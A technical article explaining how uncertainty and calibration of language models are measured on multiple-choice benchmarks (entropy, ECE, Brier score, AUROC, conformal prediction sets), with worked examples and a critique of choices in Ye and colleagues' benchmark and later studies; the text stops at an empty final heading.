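# Model size, fine-tuning and uncertainty in language model benchmarks

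## How uncertainty differs from accuracy and calibration

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually score them by accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how much probability the model gave the answer it picked. One model may put almost all its probability on the correct option while another gives that option barely more than the runner-up, and both get the same score. Ye, Yang and colleagues raised this objection to the public leaderboards of the time in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) and proposed scoring uncertainty as well as accuracy.

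Uncertainty is how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model that is very sure and badly calibrated can have the same accuracy as one that is unsure and perfectly calibrated.

### From raw scores to option probabilities

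Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. The evaluator writes out the question and its lettered options, ends the prompt with something like "Answer:", and reads the raw scores (logits) that the model computes for each letter at that point. The softmax function turns the $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

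If four answer options have raw scores of 1.95, 0, 0 and 0, softmax gives the first a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.10. Raising the first score to 3.30 changes these probabilities to 0.90 and 0.033. The chosen letter is the same in both cases, so accuracy does not measure the difference.

Ye and colleagues apply the function to six letters, A to F. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) applies it to the four letters of MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects. Both exclude every other token, so the letters' shares sum to 1 even if their original probabilities were tiny. This is a concern with chat models, which often open a reply with "Sure" or "Certainly" and may have given little probability to any letter at that position.

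Calibration also depends on the answer format. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found poorer calibration when a model had to write out the whole option than when it only had to give the letter.

### Base models and the kinds of fine-tuning

A base model is the product of pretraining, in which developers train a network only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It continues text but has not been trained to answer requests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, starts from this point.

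Those later stages differ in what the developers train on:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts paired with good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes in describing one such recipe.
- Preference training uses judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually fit a reward model to those judgments and train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the chosen and rejected answers directly.
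- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks the result, for instance whether a mathematical answer matches the key.

A released model has often been through several of these training stages. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3, an open model family, went through SFT on reasoning examples, SFT on instructions, DPO and RLVR, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). Researchers use "instruction tuning" for any one of these stages or all of them together, so a finding about it is hard to interpret without knowing which stages the model went through.

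### Entropy and confidence

The standard measure of spread is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one option holds all the probability and highest, at $\log K$, when all options are equally likely. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) divide entropy by $\log K$ so that it always lies between 0 and 1. On that scale, the 0.70 split above has an entropy of 0.68 and the 0.90 split has an entropy of 0.31. Entropy is calculated without the answer key, so it can't show whether the model is right.

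Confidence is the probability a model attaches to one answer, normally the top one ($c = \max_k p_k$). As Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, an uncertainty measure describes the spread of possible outputs and can take values in any range, sometimes above 100. A confidence measure lies between 0 and 1, so an evaluator can compare it with how often the model is correct. The usual calibration error is therefore meaningful for confidence but not for raw entropy.

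Conformal prediction produces a set of answers designed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. The number of answers in that set, called set size, is a second measure of spread. Semantic confidence, which is used for free text, is the share of a model's sampled answers that have the most common meaning.

### Calibration, Brier score and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

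$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

No finite test can check calibration at every confidence level $p$, so evaluators sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against average confidence. A calibrated model's points follow the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few questions.

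Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $n$ answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

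Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

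A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding or subtracting the same amount from every confidence leaves it unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose two models each answer ten four-option questions and get seven right. The first is 70% confident every time, the second 90% every time. For the first, confidence equals accuracy and ECE is 0. For the second, the gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The Brier scores are

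$$\frac{7(0.3)^2 + 3(0.7)^2}{10} = 0.21 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{7(0.1)^2 + 3(0.9)^2}{10} = 0.25.$$

Both models have an AUROC of 0.5. Neither would help a user decide which three answers to double-check, even though one is perfectly calibrated.

A third model also gets seven right, and is 80% confident on those seven and 60% confident on the three it gets wrong. The entropies in the table assume that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other three options.

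| | Always 70% | Always 90% | 80% when right, 60% when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean entropy (0 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| ECE (ten equal-width bins) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.136 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The third model has the worst ECE of the three and the best Brier score. A decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy explains how that can be:

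$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, resolution is how far accuracy varies between confidence levels, and the last term depends only on overall accuracy $\bar{o}$. Murphy's name for the last term, "uncertainty", is unfortunate because the term does not depend on the model's probabilities. The 70% model scores 0 − 0 + 0.21, the 90% model 0.04 − 0 + 0.21, and the third 0.136 − 0.21 + 0.21.

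Real models show the same split. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several confidence signals on 842 factual and mathematical questions, using small Qwen2.5 models. Verbalized confidence, which the model states in words when asked, had a better ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070). But agreement had double the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Verbalized confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average success rate, like a forecaster who predicts the historical average every day.

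### More certain and worse calibrated at once

From the 70% model to the 90% model, entropy falls by more than half and ECE rises from 0 to 0.2, while accuracy stays the same. Instruction tuning can have the same effect. Proskurina and colleagues tested the base and released instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU. Accuracy was 71.8% before tuning and 71.7% after, so the drop in normalized entropy from 0.430 to 0.131 did not reflect a gain in knowledge. ECE rose from 4.4% to 21.3%.

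We cannot tell from the released version which training stage was responsible. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned models themselves, using only SFT. On GlobalMMLU, a version of the exam in 42 languages, tuning the small model Gemma2-2B on one instruction dataset cut entropy from 1.787 to 0.949 and raised ECE from 0.051 to 0.317, while accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.2%. (The entropies must be in bits, since the maximum for four options is 1.39 with natural logarithms.) Training on example answers alone can therefore produce the effect, though its size varied greatly with the model and the dataset.

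### What changes ECE besides the model

ECE depends on the choice of bins. In the table, ten equal-width bins separate the third model's answers given with 80% confidence from those given with 60%. With only two bins, split at 0.5, both groups fall in the upper bin, where average confidence is 0.74 and accuracy is 0.70. ECE drops from 0.32 to 0.04 because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes this effect. Finer bins reduce it, but each bin then holds fewer answers, which makes the estimate noisier.

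Equal-width bins are also inefficient for multiple-choice tests. With four options, the top answer always has a probability of at least 0.25, so the two lowest of ten bins stay empty, while most of a confident model's answers fall into the highest one or two. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead uses 11 bins with equal numbers of answers for 1,000 questions.

The number of bins matters more when the ECEs being compared are close. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports relative shifts of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins for the verbalized confidence of GPT-5.2 on MMLU. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the ECE of LLaMA-3 on non-English questions stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% with anywhere from 10 to 25 bins. A difference like the one Proskurina and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B would remain under any sensible binning, but a near-tie might not. In the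 comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, verbalized confidence and a classifier that uses the model's internal state had ECEs of 0.033 and 0.034 with ten bins, and 0.037 and 0.050 with fifteen.

The second choice is which probabilities to count. Guo and colleagues count only the top answer's probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues count all four options, treating each as a separate prediction that is right or wrong. For the 90% model, this adds thirty predictions of 0.033. Three of them are right, a rate of 0.1, so the gap is 0.067. The weighted average gap over all forty predictions is 0.1, half the earlier figure, even though the model and its answers are the same. Kadavath and colleagues also note that counting only top answers makes ECE larger. Counting all four options uses information that the top-answer method discards. Nixon and colleagues give the example of a physician, who may care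 a good deal about the second or third most likely disease.

Published figures are therefore hard to compare across studies. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, Proskurina and colleagues report a top-answer ECE of 0.5%, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report an all-options ECE of 6.6%. Counting all options would normally lower the figure, so differences in prompts or scoring details must account for much of the gap. Both teams find that ECE rises after tuning, and comparisons like these within a single study are safer to rely on because the method stays the same.

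### Two questions about size and fine-tuning

Studies have reported different effects of model size on these measures, and the results can all be true together. Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider image classifiers had higher ECE. Among language models, Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size in almost all cases, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that ECE on MMLU fell steadily with size in the Pythia family, even though accuracy stayed near chance, because the larger models were less confident. Ye and colleagues, who measured uncertainty by set size, reported that larger models may be more uncertain than smaller ones.

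Ye and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning tends to increase uncertainty, again measured by set size, whereas Proskurina and colleagues found lower entropy after tuning in all nine of their comparisons. The effect may also depend on the kind of tuning. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, SFT generally worsened ECE, and adding RLHF afterward worsened it little further. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that RLVR raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and worsened its calibration.

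Tuning can raise or lower a model's ECE. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions on sorting users' requests by purpose, and took confidence from the probability of the whole generated answer. ECE rose in five pairs and fell in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, it roughly halved from 0.173. On MMLU, with confidence taken from the answer options, the same pair's ECE rose almost fivefold.

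## Turning benchmark questions into prediction sets

Ye and colleagues score each model mainly on its accuracy and on the average size of the answer sets it needs to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. Anyone who calculates this average has to make choices about the questions, the answer options, the prompt and the scoring rule, and several of these choices change the result.

### Five tasks in one format

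The benchmark has five datasets of 10,000 questions each. All are multiple choice, including the two that test dialogue and summarization.

| Task | Dataset | What the model picks | Original options | Worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | MMLU | The answer to an exam question | 4 | 5 |
| Reading comprehension | CosmosQA | What a short everyday story implies | 4 | 5 |
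| Commonsense inference | HellaSwag | The likeliest next event | 4 | 5 |
| Dialogue | HaluEval dialogue | The best reply | 2 | 3 |
| Summarization | HaluEval summaries | The accurate summary | 2 | 1 |

For MMLU, Ye and colleagues sampled 2,500 questions from each of four broad groups of subjects. The answers to CosmosQA's test set are not public, so they sampled from its training and development sets, and they did the same for HellaSwag. But published training data may be included in the text used to pretrain models, and a model could be both more accurate and more certain on questions that were in its pretraining text.

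Ye and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because written answers vary from one sample to the next, and they saw no deterministic, reproducible way to measure the uncertainty in those answers. With a fixed list of options, each option has a probability, and the correct one is known from the answer key.

The multiple-choice format leaves out the most in dialogue and summarization, which are writing tasks. In dialogue, the dataset supplies the conversation so far and every candidate reply, so the model never has to write a reply, ask what the user meant or stay consistent with its own earlier replies. Each item in HaluEval, a benchmark for hallucination (fluent content that is false or unsupported), pairs a sound reply or summary with a hallucinated one. A small prediction set on these tasks shows that a model can tell the two apart, but it is weak evidence about the model's certainty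 when it writes its own text. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their tests mainly assess understanding rather than generation.

### Two options that are never correct

Ye and colleagues added two wrong options, drawn at random from other questions, to each HaluEval question so that all the datasets had the same number of options. They then added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to every question in the benchmark, giving each question six options.

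Giving every question the same number of answer options makes set sizes easier to compare across tasks, but not fully comparable. A summary of a different article is much easier to rule out than a subtly false summary of the right one. For a competent model, a HaluEval question is therefore still close to a choice between two options, whereas an MMLU question has three wrong answers written for that question.

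Ye and colleagues added the last two options, "I don't know" and "None of the above", to make the tasks harder and measure uncertainty more finely. Neither is ever the correct answer. Models seldom picked them. Averaged over the five tasks, no model chose "I don't know" on more than about 2.5% of questions or "None of the above" on more than 1.1%. But a prediction set can include options that aren't the model's top choice. When Ye and colleagues removed the two options, the average set size of the small model Yi-6B fell from 2.36 to 1.89, level with Llama-2-70B and DeepSeek-67B. With the options included, those two models had clearly smaller sets than Yi-6B, averaging 2.16 and 2.15.

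Results for Yi-6B suggest that the two extra options can significantly affect the accuracy of the evaluation, although Ye and colleagues concluded that they do not. Yi-6B chose "I don't know" on 5.9% of MMLU questions, more often than any other model, and its set size on MMLU fell from 3.20 to 2.41 without the two options. The benchmark penalizes a model for shifting probability to "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, which the option seems to invite. The model gets a larger set, and it also loses the point if "I don't know" is its top choice.

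Kadavath and colleagues used "none of the above" differently, substituting it for the last option, so that it was correct whenever the option it replaced had been. The model then had to judge whether any of the other options was right, rather than only compare them. Accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply and calibration got worse. Even their largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 worked examples in the prompt did not improve its performance.

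The same reluctance to choose "none of the above" does not hurt a model's score in the benchmark of Ye and colleagues, because the option is never correct there. An evaluator who wants the option to measure something should make it the correct answer to a known share of the questions. Kadavath and colleagues got better results by showing the model a single proposed answer and asking whether it was true or false. Their largest model was well calibrated in this format, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

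### Prompts and worked examples

Ye and colleagues found in early tests that the wording of the prompt affected the results, so they used three versions and averaged the results. The base prompt contains only the question and its options, followed by "Answer:". The second version adds a general instruction that exactly one of the six options is correct, and the third describes the particular task.

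No prompt was best for every model. On the summarization task, Yi-34B had its highest accuracy with the base prompt (73.2%) and its lowest with the general instruction (69.9%). Qwen-72B did worst with the base prompt (58.3%) and best with the task description (62.5%). A benchmark with only one prompt would have favored one of these models. Averaging over the three prompts reduces that problem but triples the computation, and the average doesn't show how accurate a model is with any prompt that people would use. Someone testing a model for one application would do better to use that application's prompt.

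Each prompt also includes worked examples, which are questions with answers placed before the real question. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, was typically good without examples and improved with five. When Ye and colleagues removed the examples, Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 63.6% and its average set size grew from 2.16 to 2.72. Yi-34B changed much less. Its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.1% and its average set size from 1.93 to 1.88.

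The benchmark limits the input to 2,048 tokens, and summarization documents are long, so the summarization prompts have only one example, compared with five for MMLU. This may explain part of any difference in prediction set size between the two tasks, so it is safer to compare models on the same task.

### Reading probabilities from answer letters

The option probabilities come from the model's raw scores for the letters A to F. Kadavath and colleagues list the options with letters because a model that can't see the options has to split its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A letter is also a single token, so its probability can be read in one step. In this format, their largest base models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a reasoning test that was hard for these models, and on TruthfulQA, which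 has questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

The method is sensitive to seemingly trivial details of tokenization. A space normally follows "Answer:", and many models have one token for "B" and another for "B" with a space in front. The evaluator must choose which token to read, and published studies differ. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two choices on 15 models. Reading the token that includes the space gave higher accuracy on MMLU for every model, though the difference was not statistically significant for two of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.9% and ECE fell from 2.6% to 0.5%. Whether Llama 3.1 70B Instruct or Qwen 2.5 72B ranked first also depended on which token was read.

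Calibration did not improve in every case. The ECE of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rose from 3.9% to 4.9%. Still, *Mind the Gap* recommends the token with the space, and the accuracy results support that. With conformal prediction, either token will give sets with the intended coverage, but the probabilities differ, so the set sizes may differ too. A report should therefore state which token the evaluator read.

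### The conformal algorithm

Ye and colleagues turn these probabilities into sets using split conformal prediction, following Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The method works with any trained model and requires no assumption about how good the model's probabilities are.

1. Divide each dataset in half, with 5,000 questions for calibration and 5,000 for testing.
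2. Choose a score $s(x, y)$ for question $x$ and answer $y$ that is higher when the model finds the answer less plausible.
3. Calculate the score of the correct answer to each of the $n$ calibration questions.
4. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, here 0.1, and set the threshold $\hat{q}$ to the following quantile of those scores:

$$\hat{q} = \text{quantile}\left(\{s_1, \dots, s_n\},\ \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n}\right)$$

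5. For each test question, put every option with a score of at most $\hat{q}$ into the set. If no option qualifies, use the one with the highest probability.

The brackets $\lceil\ \rceil$ mean rounding up. With 5,000 calibration questions and an error rate of 0.1, $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is 4,500.9, so the threshold is the 4,501st smallest score. Coverage is the share of test questions whose set contains the correct answer.

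Ye and colleagues use two scores. LAC (least ambiguous set-valued classifiers) depends only on the probability of the option itself:

$$s_{\text{LAC}}(x, y) = 1 - p_y$$

APS (adaptive prediction sets) adds up the probabilities of that option and of every option ranked above it:

$$s_{\text{APS}}(x, y) = \sum_{y' :\, p_{y'} \ge p_y} p_{y'}$$

LAC applies the same minimum probability to every question. In theory it gives the smallest sets on average, but coverage can be too low on hard questions and higher than necessary on easy ones. APS accounts for how the model spreads its probability over the other options, and its sets are usually larger. For one MMLU question about muscle fatigue, Yi-34B's LAC set contained only the correct answer, A, under all three prompts. Its APS sets were A, B and D with the base prompt, A and F with the general instruction, and A and E with the task description.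 Options E and F are never correct.

Ye and colleagues average over both scores and all three prompts, so each published set size is a mean of six results. Averaging makes the set size less dependent on any one choice, but it hides large differences among the results. On HellaSwag, Qwen-14B had the smallest sets of eleven models under LAC but only the sixth smallest under APS. It is better to publish the LAC and APS results separately, with the average beside them if necessary.

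The error rate and the share of data used for calibration are also choices. Ye and colleagues varied the error rate from 0.05 to 0.3 for three sizes of Llama-2. Sets shrank as the permitted error rose, but the order of the three models never changed, which is reassuring, though it covers only one model family. An error rate of 0.1 also limits how well the test can distinguish between models whose top answer is right more than 90% of the time, because sets of one are enough for them under LAC. Using between 10% and 50% of the data for calibration made little difference to the Llama-2 results, so 1,000 calibration questions would probably have been enough.

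### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has nine calibration questions and accepts an error rate of 0.2. The LAC scores of the correct answers, in order, are

$$0.05,\ 0.10,\ 0.15,\ 0.20,\ 0.30,\ 0.40,\ 0.55,\ 0.70,\ 0.90.$$

Here $(n+1)(1-\alpha) = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70. An option enters the set if $1 - p \le 0.70$, that is, if its probability is at least 0.30.

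The table applies this threshold to two new questions. For comparison, it also gives APS scores, with an assumed APS threshold of 0.98. (A real one would come from the APS scores of the calibration questions.)

| Question | Option probability | LAC score | In the LAC set? | APS score | In the APS set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.55 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Yes | 0.87 | Yes |
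| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | No | 0.97 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | No | 1.00 | No |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.94 | No | 0.96 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.97 | No | 0.99 | No |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | No | 1.00 | No |

LAC gives two answers for the first question and one for the second, an average set size of 1.5. APS gives three answers for the first and two for the second. Both rules give the larger set to the question on which the model spreads its probability more widely.

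A lower error rate raises the threshold. At an error rate of 0.1, the threshold is the ninth smallest score, 0.90, so a prediction set includes any option with a probability of at least 0.10. The set for the first question then contains three answers. At 0.05, the formula requires the tenth smallest score, but there are only nine, so every set must include every option. When the calibration set is small, very low error rates therefore produce prediction sets that don't rule out any options.

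Because of the rule for empty sets, a nearly random guess can produce a set of one, the same size as for the question with a 90% favorite. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, none reaches the required 0.30, so the algorithm returns only the top option. This can happen only when the required probability is above an even share (0.25 for four options), which is more likely for accurate models.

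### Why coverage holds

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks that needs one assumption, exchangeability. *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition: the calibration items and the new test item have the same joint distribution in any order. Informally, nothing distinguishes the test question from the calibration questions. This holds automatically if the evaluator shuffles a dataset before splitting it.

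The $n$ calibration scores and the score of the correct answer to one new question form a set of $n+1$ scores, which we assume has no ties. Since all orders are equally likely, the new score has a probability of $1/(n+1)$ of taking each rank, from smallest to largest.

Let $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest calibration score. The correct answer enters the set when its score is no higher than that, which happens exactly when the new score is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$. So

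$$P(\text{correct answer in set}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

In the example, the new score can fall into any of ten positions among the nine calibration scores: below 0.05, between 0.05 and 0.10, and so on. Eight of these lie below 0.70, so coverage is 8/10, exactly the 80% the evaluator asked for. Kuchibhotla (2020) notes that the same reasoning underlies the rank tests of classical statistics.

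The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A model with useless probabilities still gets 90% coverage, but only because its sets contain nearly every answer option. Set size can serve as a measure of uncertainty because coverage is fixed in advance and models differ in how many answers their sets must include to reach it.

The 90% coverage is an average over all possible draws of calibration and test questions, not a guarantee for each question or kind of question. Coverage in a single run also varies by chance. With 5,000 questions in each half, the standard deviation is about 0.6 percentage points, so the lowest task result that Ye and colleagues report, 89.6%, is within the expected variation. With 50 questions in each half, the standard deviation is about 6 points.

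Without ties between scores, the formula gives coverage of at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, which is barely over 90% for 5,000 questions, but Qwen-14B's APS sets on HellaSwag covered 99.2%. The rule for empty sets is a likely reason. If the APS threshold in the example were 0.88, the second question's top option, which scores 0.90, would be excluded, leaving the set empty, and the algorithm would put that option back. An accurate model's top option is usually right in such cases, so the rule raises coverage above what the threshold provides. Ties can also raise coverage.

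### When calibration and test questions differ

If the test questions come from a different subject, their scores may not follow the same distribution, and the rank argument fails. Suppose the threshold in the example came from biology questions and the evaluator applies it to law. Coverage is then the share of law questions on which the model gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.30. That share might be 65%, whatever error rate the evaluator chose. Going from a hard subject to an easy one makes coverage higher than intended, and the sets contain unnecessary answers.

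Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested conformal prediction with LLaMA-13B on 16 MMLU subjects. They set the error rate to 0.1 and averaged results over 100 random splits. When calibration and test questions came from the same subject, coverage stayed close to the 90% target. When they calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics, coverage fell to about 83%. It deviated less from the target when the two subjects were related, as with anatomy, clinical knowledge and high school biology.

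Ye and colleagues calibrate MMLU as a whole, with one threshold for all its subjects. Both halves contain the same mixture of subjects, so the guarantee holds for the mixture but not for each subject, and coverage could be well below 90% in the subjects where a model is weakest. The same limitation applies to their experiment with a single threshold for all five tasks. Overall coverage remained above 90%, but every model needed larger sets. For Yi-34B, the average set size rose from 1.93 to 2.18.

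A separate threshold for each subject solves this but leaves fewer calibration questions for each one. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review of 106 studies by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, describes another approach that gives more weight to calibration questions resembling the test questions. It requires an estimate of how the calibration and test distributions differ, and the result is only as good as that estimate.

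Wang and colleagues instead filter out test questions that look unlike the calibration data. They compute the entropy $u$ of the model's answers to each question and compare the new question with the $N$ calibration questions:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : u_i \ge u_{N+1}\}}{N+1}$$

If only two of 99 calibration questions have an entropy at least as high as the new question's, $p$ is 0.03, and the system can decline to answer. The filter catches questions on which the model is unusually uncertain. It is unreliable for subjects in which the model is confidently wrong, since entropy is low there too. Coverage applies only to the questions that remain, so a report should give the share the filter removed.

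Wang and colleagues also found error rates above the permitted level within single subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A random split makes questions exchangeable, so error rates that stay too high suggest a fault elsewhere in the procedure. One possible cause is dropping calibration questions when none of the model's sampled answers is correct, a practice for which Wang and colleagues criticize earlier studies. This makes the calibration set easier than the test set, so the threshold is too low.

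### Models that hide their probabilities

Developers of closed models often don't release the raw scores for each letter. An evaluator can instead ask the same question many times and use the frequency of each answer. Ye and colleagues did this for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on MMLU, sampling 50 answers per question and using only the base prompt to save money. They then applied a softmax with temperature scaling to the frequencies so that no option had zero probability.

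They checked the substitute by applying both methods to Qwen-72B, whose raw scores are available. The probabilities were similar, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the distance between distributions) of 0.05. Sampling gave an accuracy of 70.3% and a set size of 2.43, against 73.6% and 2.33 from the raw scores. A three-point difference in accuracy is enough to reorder closely matched models, so a ranking shouldn't mix sampled results for some models with raw scores for others.

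Sampling takes considerable compute, since 50 samples for each of 10,000 questions means half a million answers per model. Even then, the frequencies move in steps of 0.02, and an option with a true probability of 0.01 won't appear in about 60% of cases. Because the scores are so coarse, many questions tie at the threshold.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses ranks instead of frequencies. The evaluator asks the system each question, say, ten times and sorts the distinct answers from most to least common. A question's score is the position of the first acceptable answer. If the most common answer is acceptable on 80 of 99 calibration questions, the system's "reliability level" is 80/(99 + 1), or 80%. In the experiments, this level ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on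 TruthfulQA.

Sampling can also miss the correct answer, in which case no set of sampled answers will contain it. Mouzouni adds a flag to the set to show that the answer may lie outside the samples. The method guarantees that the set either contains an acceptable answer or carries the flag. This guarantee is weaker than it seems. If the threshold requires two answers, every question on which all ten samples agree gets the flag, because there is no second answer to include. When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples only makes that answer look more certain.

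Researchers disagree about how much is lost without the raw scores. Mouzouni writes that methods with access to them produce smaller sets because frequencies carry less information. Ashby and colleagues expected the same, but in their review, methods without raw scores tended to have smaller sets and coverage closer to the target. Their averages combine different models, tasks and methods, and the advantage was greater for open-ended text. The Qwen-72B comparison is more direct for multiple-choice questions, and there the raw scores gave smaller sets despite higher coverage (93.3% against 90.5%).

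Other studies have kept the conformal step and changed the scores it uses. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025), which also divides its data in half, found that stronger models reached the same coverage with smaller sets. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) samples answers too, but scores them with the model's internal representations, so its method doesn't work on a closed model. The rank argument holds for any score that the evaluator fixes before looking at the calibration data.

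### Questions with retrieved documents

Later evaluations apply the procedure to new kinds of questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports accuracy and the sizes of LAC and APS prediction sets for medical questions. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. Its eight datasets cover health, programming, science, mathematics and general text.

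Many of the original tasks require a written answer, so Nguyen and colleagues had to create wrong options. They gave the relevant documents to Gemini, Google's language model, and prompted it to write false but plausible answers, each with an invented document to support it. A second model checked whether at least one wrong option seemed to follow logically from the correct answer, as a sign that the question was hard enough. If none did, Gemini generated new options. On CRAG, a set of general questions, 31% of items passed with a simple prompt and 96% passed after three rounds with a better prompt.

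This check is risky because an option that really does follow from the correct answer is true, and so can't serve as a wrong answer. The benchmark relies on the human annotators who reviewed the final questions to catch such cases. Random options like those in the HaluEval questions carry less of this risk but are too easy to rule out. Writing good wrong answers is probably the hardest part of converting an open-ended task.

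The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first without retrieval and then with the simplest method, which searches once and answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Set size without | Set size with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCA (a code repository) | 0.21 | 0.76 | 4.64 | 2.46 |
| DialFact (claims in dialogue) | 0.47 | 0.72 | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| HealthVer (health claims) | 0.45 | 0.54 | 2.62 | 2.65 |
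| ODEX (programming) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.66 | 1.69 |

Documents helped most where the model did badly without them. On HealthVer, accuracy rose by nine points, but set size, which measures the model's uncertainty, hardly changed.

A more complex method, REPLUG, runs the model on each document separately and combines the probabilities. On the code repository it had an accuracy of 0.73, but its average set size of 4.63 was as large as with no documents. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to disagreement between the documents. However, set sizes are only comparable when coverage is about equal, and REPLUG's sets covered 97% of the correct answers when the target was 90%. They were therefore larger than they had to be, which may be part of the explanation.

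Nguyen and colleagues also mixed ten irrelevant documents with the ten that the search returned. Results on ODEX, where the model did well without any documents, barely changed. On DialFact and the code repository, most methods became less accurate and less certain. The documents are part of the input, so the exchangeability assumption applies to them too. An evaluator who calibrates with clean search results has no guarantee of coverage once the search starts returning irrelevant documents, even if the questions stay the same.

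## What set size measures and what it misses

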